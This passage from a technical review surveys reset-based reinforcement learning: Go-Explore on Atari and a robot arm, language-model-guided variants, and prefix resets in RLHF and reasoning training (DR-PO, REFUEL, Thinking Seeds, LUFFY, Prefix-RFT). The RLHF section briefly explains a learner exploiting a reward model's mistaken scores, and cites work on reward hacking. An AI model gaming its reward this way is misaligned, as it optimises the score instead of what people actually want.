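The search produces a list of actions, which can fail if anything in the game changes. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, robustification, which trains a neural network with Salimans and Chen's backward method. This phase uses trajectories from the search in place of the human demonstration and adds random disturbances to the game.

Lehman and colleagues found the backward method somewhat unreliable with one demonstration, so they used several. In the later Atari experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues used ten demonstrations, each from a separate search, plus a "virtual" demonstration consisting of the game's ordinary starting state.

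Go-Explore uses resets for two purposes. During the search, resets help it find new states, usually without training anything. During robustification, they let a policy practice from states along a successful route. These states are off-policy because random actions found them before the policy existed.

### Results on games and a robot arm

Ecoffet and colleagues ran both phases on eleven Atari games that were hard to explore or that algorithms still played worse than people did. The table shows five of these games, for runs in which Go-Explore's cells were based only on the screen image.

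| Game | Best score from the search | Trained policy | Best earlier algorithm | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Skiing | −4,242 | −3,660 | −10,386 | −4,336 |

The trained policies beat the average human in all eleven games. In seven of them they also scored higher than the trajectories they had learned from, even though the policies faced random disturbances and the search did not. On Gravitar, the policy scored almost 50% lower than its trajectories. Gravitar is also one of the two games on which Salimans and Chen could not get the backward method to work, so the second phase still seems hard there.

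The search alone found trajectories with above-human scores in all 55 Atari games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried. They trained policies for only 11 of these games because training for the other 44 would have cost too much and existing algorithms already played those games well.

A typical search took 2 billion frames, and training a policy took another 10 billion. Each policy learned from ten searches, so it required about 30 billion frames in total, or roughly 16 years of continuous play at normal speed.

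Using some knowledge of the game to define the cells greatly raised the scores. For Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues defined a cell by the player's level, room, position and keys, which small hand-written programs extracted from the screen. The trained policies averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of 1.2 million. On Pitfall, with cells based on room and position, they averaged 102,571 points out of a maximum of about 112,000. The neural networks still received only the screen as input.

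For Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore also used a different rule for choosing cells. A cell was ten times less likely to be chosen for each level it lay below the highest level reached so far. Cells with unexplored neighbours got a bonus, and so did the cell with the most keys at any given location. A similar rule for Pitfall made no substantial difference.

The robot task was to pick up an object and put it on a target shelf, one of four, two of which were behind latched doors. The only reward came when the object was on the target shelf. PPO, a standard policy gradient method, never received a reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore reliably found successful trajectories within 20 million frames, and 198 of 200 training runs then produced a reliable policy.

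Ecoffet and colleagues also compared Go-Explore with PPO plus a novelty bonus based on the same cells, which earned no reward in 2 billion frames. This comparison is more informative because both methods had the same knowledge of what counts as a new state. In all 20 runs they analysed, the robot touched the object and closed the gripper around it at some point. But in 18 of them, it gripped the object in at most a tenth as many episodes as it touched it. It seems the agent could stumble on a grip but couldn't reliably repeat it, which fits the derailment explanation.

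### Was the comparison fair?

The 2018 announcement of Go-Explore drew immediate criticism. Competing algorithms had to play every episode from the start, while Go-Explore could load a saved game at any time. Some critics considered this closer to search than to reinforcement learning. Others objected that the search relied on a deterministic game.

The test conditions differed too. Lehman and colleagues tested their policies by making the player do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of the game. Some of the competing algorithms faced sticky actions, a harder test introduced in 2017, in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

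Lehman and colleagues answered this last complaint within weeks. They tested the existing policies with sticky actions, then trained new ones with sticky actions in the second phase.

| Game and type of cell | Random idle start | Sticky actions, old policies | Sticky actions, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, screen image | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, game knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
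| Pitfall, game knowledge | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The original policies lost between 45% and 85% of their scores, so the criticism had merit. Retraining recovered most of the loss in two of the three cases, and every score remained above the previous best. These results show that the final policies can handle sticky actions and are not just replaying a memorized list of moves.

Lehman and colleagues had no results at the time showing whether Go-Explore could explore a game that is random from the beginning of training. They argued that this ability is often unnecessary, because engineers usually train robots in simulators, which they can make deterministic, and only care whether the finished robot copes with the real world. They proposed one benchmark with randomness only in testing and another with randomness in training as well. They conceded that Random Network Distillation,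 an exploration method based on a novelty bonus, then held the record on Montezuma's Revenge for the second kind.

Ecoffet and colleagues later closed part of this gap with policy-based Go-Explore, which never restores a saved state. It trains one policy that takes a target cell as an extra input. To return to an archived cell, the policy follows the recorded route one cell at a time, with a small reward for each cell it reaches. It may skip up to nine cells ahead, which lets it find shortcuts. After arriving, it explores either with random actions or by aiming for further cells.

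With game-knowledge cells, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, both well above earlier algorithms and the average human. After returning to a cell, the agent found about four times as many new cells by aiming for further cells as by taking random actions. It also found about twice as many new cells on the way back as it did with random actions after arriving.

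These results show that Go-Explore doesn't need to restore states or rely on determinism. But they cover only two games, and the agent used cells that encoded rooms, positions and keys, information that most competing methods didn't have. The version that restores states also scores much higher, by a factor of about 18 on Montezuma's Revenge and 5 on Pitfall. Resets are therefore probably a large advantage in practice, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

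A more basic limit is that any method that learns from its best trajectories may learn from ones that succeeded by luck. If a door opens at random in one game out of a thousand, the search may record a route through it that no policy can reliably repeat. This was not a major obstacle in Ecoffet and colleagues' experiments, but it could be in tasks where luck plays a bigger part. They suggest exploring with a policy in the random environment, which would show early on that such routes are unreliable.

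### Finding bugs and learning the cells

Some uses of Go-Explore don't need a robust policy. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) uses it to look for places where a player can fall through the floor or get stuck in a wall. Go-Explore saves checkpoints across the map and explores from the promising ones. A single sequence of actions that triggers the bug is enough for a tester. Koren and Kochenderfer's search for simulated car accidents similarly needs only examples of failure.

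Other work tries to remove the hand-designed parts. Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, describe two such attempts from 2023. Latent Go-Explore learns a compressed representation of states and returns to states in its thinly populated regions, so it needs no cells. HuGE relies on people to judge which of two candidate goals looks more promising. Lu and colleagues object that a learned representation needs periodic retraining and could easily miss rare discoveries, and they propose using a language model instead.

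### Letting a language model choose

Intelligent Go-Explore keeps the archive but uses a language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, for all three decisions. The model picks the most promising state from a list of the archived ones, chooses the actions to try from there, and then decides which of the new states are interesting enough to keep. As in the original Go-Explore, the program returns to a state by restoring it.

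Lu and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid that it can only partly see, following an instruction such as putting one object next to another. In TextWorld, it plays text adventures, including one where it must find ingredients and cook a meal.

They also replaced each of the model's decisions in turn with an unintelligent rule. The rule for states and actions was to choose uniformly at random, and the rule for the archive was to keep everything. The table gives the success rates in percent.

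| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, placing an object | TextWorld, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Random choice of actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Archive keeps every state | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three replaced | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| Original Go-Explore, choosing by visit counts | 38 | 4 | 0 |

The choice of starting state hardly matters in the Game of 24, which takes only three moves. It matters more in the longer tasks, although each figure for those tasks comes from only 25 runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Filtering the archive also helps in the longer tasks. Without filtering, the BabyAI archive grew about eight times as large, which gave the model more irrelevant states to read.

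Good actions matter even more than good starting states, partly because the budget is small. In BabyAI, the method had 250 steps per task, whereas the original Go-Explore used millions or billions, enough for random actions to succeed eventually. The comparison therefore shows that a language model can save an enormous number of steps, but not that the original Go-Explore would fail with its usual budget.

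A language model also tends to repeat actions it has already tried, so Lu and colleagues gave it a list of those actions for each state. Without this list, its success rate in the Game of 24 fell from 100% to 33%.

The archive lets the model abandon a bad line of play, which agents that keep going in a single episode cannot do. In Coin Collector, a TextWorld game set in a maze, Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method tested that found the coin. It went back to rooms with unexplored exits and dropped rooms whose exits it had already tried. Reflexion, an agent that reviews its previous attempt before trying again, never did better in TextWorld than ReAct, the simpler agent it is based on. Lu and colleagues suspect that the record of earlier attempts became too long for the model to use.

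Unlike the original, Intelligent Go-Explore has no second phase. It finds a solution to one task without changing the model's weights, so the model is no better at the next task. Lu and colleagues suggest using the solutions for reinforcement learning, which would turn the archive into a source of training states again.

### Archives for language-model agents since 2025

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) argues that the instruction to pick a "promising" state is ill-defined. Its method, GLoW, maintains a written model of the whole task, which the language model uses to judge the value of archived states. GLoW then makes several attempts from the chosen state, updating a second, local model after each one to guide the next. This lets it learn from the outcomes of different choices at the same state, much as *VinePPO* compares several continuations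 of a partial solution, but GLoW stores what it learns as text.

In *AutoContext* (2025), the agent returns to earlier states to fill gaps in its knowledge. It keeps a document about its surroundings, in which some entries are still marked "Unknown", and a set of trees that record the actions it has tried and their results. A language model searches these trees for a state from which a few more actions could fill a gap. It has to skip actions that failed and choose a state that differs clearly from earlier starting points.

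The chosen path must already be in the trees, so the agent can't start from a state it has only imagined. A local simulator provides this kind of access. In one example, the path goes from the kitchen through a rest and then east. Going back makes the document more complete, and an agent can read it before starting the task from the beginning.

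## Resets in learning from human feedback

Go-Explore has to search for the states it returns to. In language tasks, people have often already written complete answers, and the first part of any of them can serve as a starting state. Researchers in natural language processing began training models from partial answers in the 2000s.

### One policy opens, another finishes

The early work concerned structured prediction, where an output has many parts that depend on each other, such as a grammatical label for every word in a sentence. *Learning as Search Optimization* (Daumé and Marcu, 2005) treated producing such an output as a search through partial answers and trained the model during that search. If none of the partial answers still under consideration is correct, the method adjusts the model and restarts the search from a correct one.

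*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) turned the problem into ordinary classification with an algorithm called SEARN. In a sentence, for example, SEARN lets its current policy label the first seven words, which is the roll-in. It then tries each possible label for the eighth word and lets the policy label the rest, which is the roll-out. SEARN counts the errors that follow from each choice and trains a classifier to pick the best one. The initial policy uses the correct labels for the training sentences. SEARN mixes a little of each new classifier into the policy, much as CPI does (Langford co-wrote both), so the classifiers gradually replace the initial policy.

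SEARN's theory also requires very small steps. According to *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), an output with T parts needs a mixing weight of 1/T³ and up to 2T³ ln T rounds. For a 20-word output, the weight is 1/8,000 and the limit is about 48,000 rounds. With these settings, the final policy is not much worse than the initial one if the classification problems are easy.

Most theoretical analyses include some openings generated by the learner, because it will later have to act in the states they lead to. But *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (2019) reports that openings from a policy that knows the right answer often work best in experiments. The likely reason is that an untrained learner's openings are too noisy to be useful.

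### PPO with a guide

Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to language models in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*. Their method, PPO++, is PPO except that a guide model writes the opening of the text in a set fraction of episodes. The learner takes over at a random point and receives a reward for the finished text. They also tested AggreVaTeD, in which the guide finishes the text and the learner is trained to prefer tokens from which the guide's completions earn the highest rewards.

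The guide was the same model that the learner started from, sampled with a rule that excludes unlikely tokens. The guide's openings were therefore much like the learner's own at first, and became more off-policy as the learner changed. PPO++ mainly trained the learner to continue openings that its initial version might have written.

PPO++ improved only slightly on PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, a judge model preferred PPO++'s summary to the human-written one 55.0% of the time, compared with 54.3% for PPO and 49.0% for AggreVaTeD. Each method had only one training run. Using the best of eight generated summaries per post widened the gap between PPO++ and PPO from 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points (60.3% against 57.5%). The two methods performed about equally well at writing positive film reviews and at writing sentences from given words.

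### Learning a reward from comparisons

The summarization task used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, describe its three steps. A language model first learns to imitate human-written summaries, which produces the supervised model. Next, people compare pairs of summaries, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred one higher. A score difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring summary, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the supervised model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

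reward = r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x)/π_0(y|x))

Here r is the score of summary y for post x, π_0 is the supervised model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

The penalty is necessary because the reward model is reliable only for text like its training data. Suppose the supervised model writes a certain bad summary once in a million tries. A training set of about 93,000 comparisons almost certainly doesn't include it, so the reward model's score for it is a guess. If that score is very high, a learner without a penalty will write this summary every time. The penalty discourages this because it is largest for text least represented in the training data. A learner that always writes this summary receives a penalty of λ ln(1,000,000), or 13.8λ, whereas one that only doubles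 a summary's probability receives a penalty of 0.69λ each time it writes that summary.

### DR-PO

In 2024, Chang and colleagues replaced the guide with stored text. Their algorithm, Dataset Reset Policy Optimization (DR-PO), works as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to the human comparisons.
2. Choose a prompt with a stored answer, and cut the answer at a random point.
3. Give the prompt and the first part of the answer to the current policy, and let it write the rest.
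4. Score the result with the reward model and subtract the penalty.
5. After a batch of such episodes, update the policy on the tokens it wrote, and go back to step 2.

One suggestion for a learner that can't be reset directly is to have the supervised model write the opening, as in PPO++. For a language model, DR-PO needs no more memory or computation than PPO, because only the starting points differ. Setlur and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the computation needed to produce the stored answers.

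### The guarantee, term by term

In the theoretical version, the stored answers come from the supervised model itself. The policy update is a natural policy gradient step. After T rounds, with high probability, the final policy π satisfies

J(π_ref) − J(π) ≤ (√C_answer + √C_near) E_reward + 2H √C_step E_value + 2H^1.5 R log(C_step)/√T + λH log(C_step)

for any reference policy π_ref that meets the coverage assumptions below. H is the length of the answer in tokens, and R is the largest possible total reward.

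The first term, the reward error E_reward, shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of human comparisons. The second term, the error E_value in estimating action values, shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of reset episodes in each round. The last two terms are the optimization error, which falls with more rounds and a weaker penalty.

The three C's measure coverage, each as a largest ratio to the supervised model's probabilities:

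- C_answer compares the probabilities that π_ref gives to complete answers.
- C_step compares how often π_ref reaches each state and takes each action there.
- C_near compares the complete answers of every policy within a certain KL divergence of the supervised model. Training can move the policy by at most TR/λ in any state.

Complete answers have to be covered because they are what people compare. A reward model trained only on poor summaries may not score an excellent one highly. For text, C_step and C_answer are equal because the last state plus the last token is the whole answer. If the supervised model writes some answer a hundredth as often as π_ref does, both coefficients are at least 100, which multiplies the errors by at least ten.

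C_near is the weak point of the guarantee. A smaller λ reduces the optimization error but lets the policy move further from the supervised model, where the reward model may be wrong. To come within ε of π_ref, Chang and colleagues choose λ and T so that the allowed divergence grows as 1/ε³. A divergence that large would allow a policy that always writes an answer the supervised model writes once in a million tries, so C_near would be at least a million. The number of comparisons needed is therefore polynomial in 1/ε only if C_near stays moderate.

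The constants are also large. With H = 50, R = 1, coverage of 100 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires about 9.5 billion rounds. The experiments used roughly 230 batches per pass through the data.

Huang and colleagues find a similar tension in their work on coverage collapse. The policy can become nearly optimal only if the penalty tied to the base model is weak, but a weak penalty may take effect too late to prevent the collapse. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested Huang and colleagues' remedy, reference resets, in RLHF. Reference resets worked better than gradually weakening a penalty tied to the original model, which worked better than a fixed penalty. DR-PO's theoretical update already contains a second penalty for moving away from the latest policy.

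### Results on summaries and dialogue

The main experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of 600 Reddit posts with human-written ones. The win rate is the share of summaries that GPT-4 chose over the human-written ones, averaged over three training runs. DPO, one of the baselines, learns directly from human preference comparisons, without a separate reward model.

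| Method | Win rate | Reward model score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 31.6% | −0.51 | – |
| DPO | 52.6% | – | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 1.17 | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 1.52 | 16.8 |

DR-PO scored higher than PPO with almost the same drift. After subtracting the drift penalty, using the training λ of 0.05, DR-PO scored 0.68 and PPO 0.35. DR-PO's summaries were no closer in wording to the human ones than PPO's on standard overlap measures, even though every training episode began with human text.

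Chang and colleagues also varied the share of episodes that began with a reset, with one run for each setting.

| Share of resets | 0% (PPO) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 60.7% | 61.7% | 66.5% | 64.3% | 68.5% |

With 600 posts, each win rate has a sampling error of about two points, so the upward trend is more convincing than any difference between neighbouring settings.

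Surprisingly, 100% did best. In the published code, a reset supplies at least the first token of the answer, so this model was almost never trained to start a summary, yet every test began from the prompt alone. The same network writes every token, so what it learns about continuing a summary probably carries over to starting one. The supervised model could also write reasonable openings already.

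Unlike the learner in the combination lock, PPO gets a score for every summary it writes, so the resets can't be helping by making a first reward possible. They may help by exposing the learner to more varied openings, or by making it easier to learn which continuations score well, but these results don't separate the two explanations.

Chang and colleagues then tested the models, without further training, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. DR-PO won 12.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, PPO 8.5% and DPO 6.0%. A supervised model trained on the news articles won 10.5%. This is evidence that DR-PO had not merely overfitted to the Reddit summaries, although all the models lost most of their comparisons.

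They also trained models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. DR-PO had the highest win rate at each size. DR-PO and PPO improved more than the other methods from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

### How much to trust the gain

The theory does not apply directly to these experiments, because it assumes resets to text from the supervised model and the summarization runs reset to human references. The supervised model was trained to imitate those references, so they were probably not very different from the text it generates. Still, coverage by one source of text doesn't imply coverage by the other. The references also weren't especially good by GPT-4's standards, since it preferred DR-PO's summaries 70% of the time. As with the mediocre demonstrations in *Backplay*, the learner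 could improve on the references even though it started from their openings.

GPT-4's preferences may differ from people's. It was instructed to judge accuracy, coverage and coherence, and a longer summary can cover more. In one published example, GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summary for its detail and called the human one "too abbreviated". Human references are often shorter than the 53-token limit, while the models could use all of it. A preference for longer summaries could inflate every model's win rate, and it could favour DR-PO over PPO if DR-PO's summaries were longer. Another published DR-PO summary nearly copies the title of the post.

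The reward model matched people's choices on only 66% of the summary comparisons, so a higher score from it is weak evidence of a better summary.

The PPO baseline may also have been weak. *REBEL* (2024), by an overlapping group of researchers, used the same task, model size and type of judge. Its PPO runs won 67.4% of comparisons. Its own method, which doesn't reset partway through an answer, won 70.2%, the same as DR-PO. Against that PPO result, DR-PO's lead would shrink from 7.9 points to 2.8. The results are only roughly comparable, because REBEL's PPO runs drifted much further from the supervised model, with a KL divergence of 27 instead of 16. But they suggest that better tuning or a weaker KL penalty can provide much of the same gain.

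### When the opening is a conversation

The clearest evidence against resetting to stored text comes from dialogue. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for conversations of up to five turns in *Regressing the Relative Future*. One baseline reset the model to a random turn in a stored conversation and trained it on the rest. In their method, REFUEL, the current model holds a whole conversation with a simulated user, then returns to a random turn and generates a second reply and continuation. The difference between the two final scores estimates how much better one reply was than the other.

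REFUEL therefore also resets, but to states the learner reached itself. The table shows the percentage of the time that GPT-4 preferred each model's conversation to the original model's. The stored-conversation baseline is the version that used *REBEL*'s update rule.

| Training states | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
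| The learner's own (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Resets to stored conversations did better on the first turn but worse from the third turn on. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. In a real conversation, the model continues from its own earlier replies, which may differ from those in the dataset.

The REFUEL paper also reports a simpler test in which the user's questions came from a dataset and did not depend on the model's replies. On Anthropic HH, REFUEL had a win rate of 82.8%, compared with 78.6% for the stored-conversation baseline. On UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, the win rates were 79.6% and 34.4%. Stored openings can't fully explain the baseline's low score on UltraInteract, because a model trained from them on only the last turn won 70.4%.

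Starting from an opening the policy didn't write is probably less risky in summarization, where the opening is a few dozen tokens at most and resembles what the supervised model would write, than in conversation, where it can include several full replies from another model and a user's reactions to them. Using the learner's own states also has a drawback. REFUEL's guarantee requires the current policy to cover a good policy's states in every round, whereas DR-PO gets that coverage from the supervised model, which doesn't change during training.

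DR-PO's advantage has only partly held up. It beat PPO by a fairly large margin in its own experiments, but a stronger PPO baseline nearly matches it, and the approach does worse than REFUEL in dialogue. There seems to be no independent replication with larger models or human judges. Some later work on resets avoids the reward model by using problems whose answers a program can check. Samanta and colleagues, for example, reset the model to steps in its own failed solutions.

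## Using another policy's states without copying its actions

A recorded answer gives a learner both states (the partial answers) and actions (the tokens that the other policy chose next). If a proof opens by looking at the smallest counterexample, the learner can practise from that opening without learning to write the recorded next line. There are three common ways to use such an answer:

- Fine-tuning makes every recorded token more likely, so the learner imitates the actions.
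- Importance-weighted training also updates the learner on the recorded tokens, but uses the reward to decide the direction of the update and a weight to correct for the fact that another policy wrote them.
- A masked reset uses only the states, so the learner trains on its own continuation and not on the prefix.

Setlur and colleagues chose masked resets because fine-tuning on a few correct solutions soon made a model's answers less varied, and because importance weighting was unstable.

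### Why reweighting fails on long answers

Suppose an older policy μ generated the data and we want to improve the current policy π. The correct weight for an answer is its probability under π divided by its probability under μ. Each probability is a product over tokens, so the weight is a product of per-token ratios. If each token is 10% more likely under π than under μ, the weight is 2.6 after ten tokens and about 13,800 after 100, and if each token is 10% less likely, the weight after 100 tokens is about 0.00003.

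Real answers mix both kinds of token, but the problem remains. Suppose μ chooses between two tokens with equal probability at every step, while π chooses them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. Each token's weight is 1.1 or 0.9, and the average is 1. But for a 1,000-token answer, the average squared weight of the whole answer is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. As a rule of thumb, the learner needs that many recorded answers to learn as much as it would from one answer of its own.

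PPO and related methods avoid these huge products by weighting each token only by its own ratio. They also clip the ratio, which means they ignore updates that would push it further outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.28. In the first example, the hundredth token gets a weight of 1.1 instead of 13,800. This leaves out a factor of about 12,500, which is how many times more likely π was to write the 99 tokens before it.

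Yang and colleagues bound the error that this omission causes in the average gradient at token t:

error ≤ 2G × TV(d_t^μ, d_t^π) ≤ G × √(2(K_1 + … + K_{t−1}))

G is the largest size of the average gradient in any one state at that position. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two policies' distributions of partial answers differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. K_j is the average KL divergence between the two policies' distributions for token j. These divergences add up along the answer, and Pinsker's inequality converts their sum into a bound on TV. The distance can't shrink at later positions because each state contains all the text so far.

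In the 55/45 example, K_j is about 0.005. The bound reaches G after 100 tokens and 2G, the largest possible error, after 400, so it is uninformative beyond that point. Two versions of a model a few updates apart differ much less. If K_j is 0.00001, the bound is only 0.28G after 4,000 tokens.

A masked reset needs no importance weights, because π generates every token it trains on. The learner optimizes its average reward from the reset states, and how useful that is depends on coverage, as it does for CPI and PSDP. The advantage of a token in a given state doesn't depend on how the learner got there, so a reset only changes how often the learner trains in that state.

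### Thinking Seeds

Yang and colleagues take their prefixes from the model's own recent answers, so they don't need a stronger model. They do this because training narrows the range of answers a model writes, and a partial solution it has stopped producing no longer contributes to the gradient, even if it was a good start.

They tested this idea with a relay, in which an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) wrote the first half of each answer and the final model wrote the rest. They compared this with the final model alone, using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Below k = 8 neither was consistently better, but from k = 8 upwards the relay scored higher on the harder benchmarks. So the final model can finish some solutions that it rarely starts. However, the comparison leaves out the earlier checkpoint alone, which might also do well with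 many attempts because it is less narrowly trained.

Thinking Seeds applies the relay during training, in cycles of T updates. At the start of a cycle, the model answers each question in the next T batches eight times. It trains on the first batch as usual. For each later batch, the procedure cuts the stored answers, for example halfway, and the latest version of the model writes new endings. With T = 8, no prefix is more than seven updates old. One version of the method masks the prefixes, while the other also trains on them, with token-level weights.

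The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, using the version that trains on the prefixes.

| Model | Ordinary training | Cut at a fixed fraction | Cut at an uncertain token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.30 | 51.16 | 49.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.77 | 54.45 | 49.46 |

The last column uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The procedure cuts each answer at one of its 32 highest-entropy tokens, so that the current model chooses how to continue at an important point. These cuts often fall at words like "So" or "Since", whereas cuts at a fixed fraction of the answer often fall in the middle of a calculation. On the smaller model, cutting at uncertain tokens scored 4.3 points below ordinary training, even though it seems the more sensible rule. Yang and colleagues point to the difference in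 where the cuts fall, but that doesn't explain why starting at a natural break should be worse.

For coding, they reused settings from the mathematics experiments with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. On LiveCodeBench-v6, ordinary training scored 48.58, training with the prefix tokens included in the loss scored 50.20, and masking them scored 52.19. This is their only test of masking. The masked and unmasked versions also average the loss over different numbers of tokens, which may explain part of the gap between them.

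Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the 0.68-point gain on the smaller mathematics model could easily be noise. Half of the larger model's gain comes from a single benchmark, AMC23.

Their test of different cycle lengths raises another doubt. With T = 2, the prefixes are only one update old and affect only half of the batches. Since this version also trains on the prefixes, its data should be almost the same as in ordinary training. Yet it scored 50.64, 2.3 points above the baseline and close to the results for T = 4, 8 and 16. Recovering lost states can hardly explain that gain. The baseline run may have been unlucky, which would make every setting look good by comparison.

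At T = 8 with cuts halfway, the method makes the model generate 44% more tokens, but each training step takes only 10–20% longer, partly because processing an existing prefix is faster than generating one.

### One prefix per answer, or one per group

Most reinforcement learning on checkable problems now uses GRPO or a variant of it. The model answers each question several times, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. If every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight answers per question, this happens to 66% of groups at a 5% success rate but only 27% at 15%, so prefixes that raise the success rate let the model learn from more groups.

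Thinking Seeds gives each of the eight answers in a group its own prefix. Suppose half of the prefixes for a question always lead to success and the other half always lead to failure. If all eight answers shared a prefix, every group would have identical rewards and produce no update, whereas separate prefixes would reduce this to fewer than 1% of groups.

Yang and colleagues present this as a possible benefit, but the model learns which openings are good only if training includes the prefix tokens. If training masks them, the updates in this example are only noise, because the prefix has already decided the outcome and the updates reinforce or discourage whatever the model wrote next. Continuations can be compared more fairly when they share a prefix.

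### Training on a stronger model's tokens

Some methods deliberately train on another model's tokens, because a stronger model's choices may be worth learning. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which puts one complete solution by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a group with seven of the learner's own. If all seven fail, DeepSeek-R1's solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has an advantage of −0.125. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero, so the learner imitates DeepSeek-R1 most on the problems it solves least often.

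The correct weight for a borrowed token is the learner's probability divided by DeepSeek-R1's. Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probability to 1, partly because the two models tokenize text differently. This treats the stored solution as the only one DeepSeek-R1 could have written, so the weight no longer properly corrects for the difference between the two models. They also drop clipping for borrowed tokens.

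It also means the learner trains least on the tokens it finds least likely. In early tests, the learner reinforced the parts of the solution it would probably have written anyway, and its answers quickly became less varied. Yan and colleagues therefore replace the weight p with p/(p + 0.1), where p is the learner's probability of the token. This makes the gradient about eight times larger for a token with 1% probability and ten times smaller for one with 90%.

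With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.2 for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence for LUFFY comes from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose training reward on a set of hard problems fell to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

LUFFY did worse when Yang and colleagues ran it as a baseline, scoring 46.26 on the same Qwen model and 48.54 on the distilled one, both below ordinary training. They had to leave out solutions that didn't fit the model's context window (4,000 tokens for the Qwen model), which may have removed much of what LUFFY learns from. The distilled model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it may have had less to gain.

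*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2025) introduces Prefix-RFT, which combines a reset with imitation. Of the eight answers to each question, the learner writes seven from the question alone. The eighth starts with part of a DeepSeek-R1 solution, which the learner finishes, and the learner also trains on some of the prefix tokens. The weight of those tokens depends on the reward for the whole answer, so a prefix has a strong effect on training when it leads to success and the other attempts fail.

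Only the highest-entropy 20% of prefix tokens count toward training. The learner's top choice matches the recorded token 30% of the time among these tokens, compared with 99.9% among the lowest-entropy 20%, where there is almost nothing to learn.

Prefix-RFT averaged 51.8 with the same model and data as LUFFY. It also solved more problems when given 2,048 attempts at each. On AIME 2025 it reached 76.7%, compared with 70.0% for both ordinary reinforcement learning and the untrained model, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

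### Does masking help?

The two papers that compare masking with training on the prefix disagree. The two columns use different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| What happens to the prefix tokens | Coding, prefixes from the model's own earlier answers | Mathematics, prefixes from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No prefixes (ordinary training) | 48.58 | 45.5 |
| Masked | 52.19 | 45.4 |
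| All trained | 50.20 | 45.7 |
| Only the 20% most uncertain trained | – | 51.8 |

This pattern makes sense if the value of imitating a prefix depends on which model wrote it. A model has little to learn from imitating its own answers from a few updates ago, but DeepSeek-R1's tokens contain reasoning the model may lack. Huang and colleagues conclude that learning from the prefix is crucial.

But their masked version is a poor test of resets. It compares one answer that starts from the prefix with seven that don't, so that answer's advantage mostly reflects the prefix. If the prefix makes success easy, the model gets strong credit for an ordinary continuation and none for the prefix itself.

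Huang and colleagues also tried a variant modelled on DR-PO, in which all eight answers continue from the same masked prefix. This variant removes the unfair comparison but scored only 33.8, which they attribute to training with prefixes and testing without them. DR-PO did best with a reset in every episode, but it started from a model that could already write a reasonable summary opening. A model that can't already write a good opening to a long solution, and almost never practises writing one, has no obvious way to learn how.

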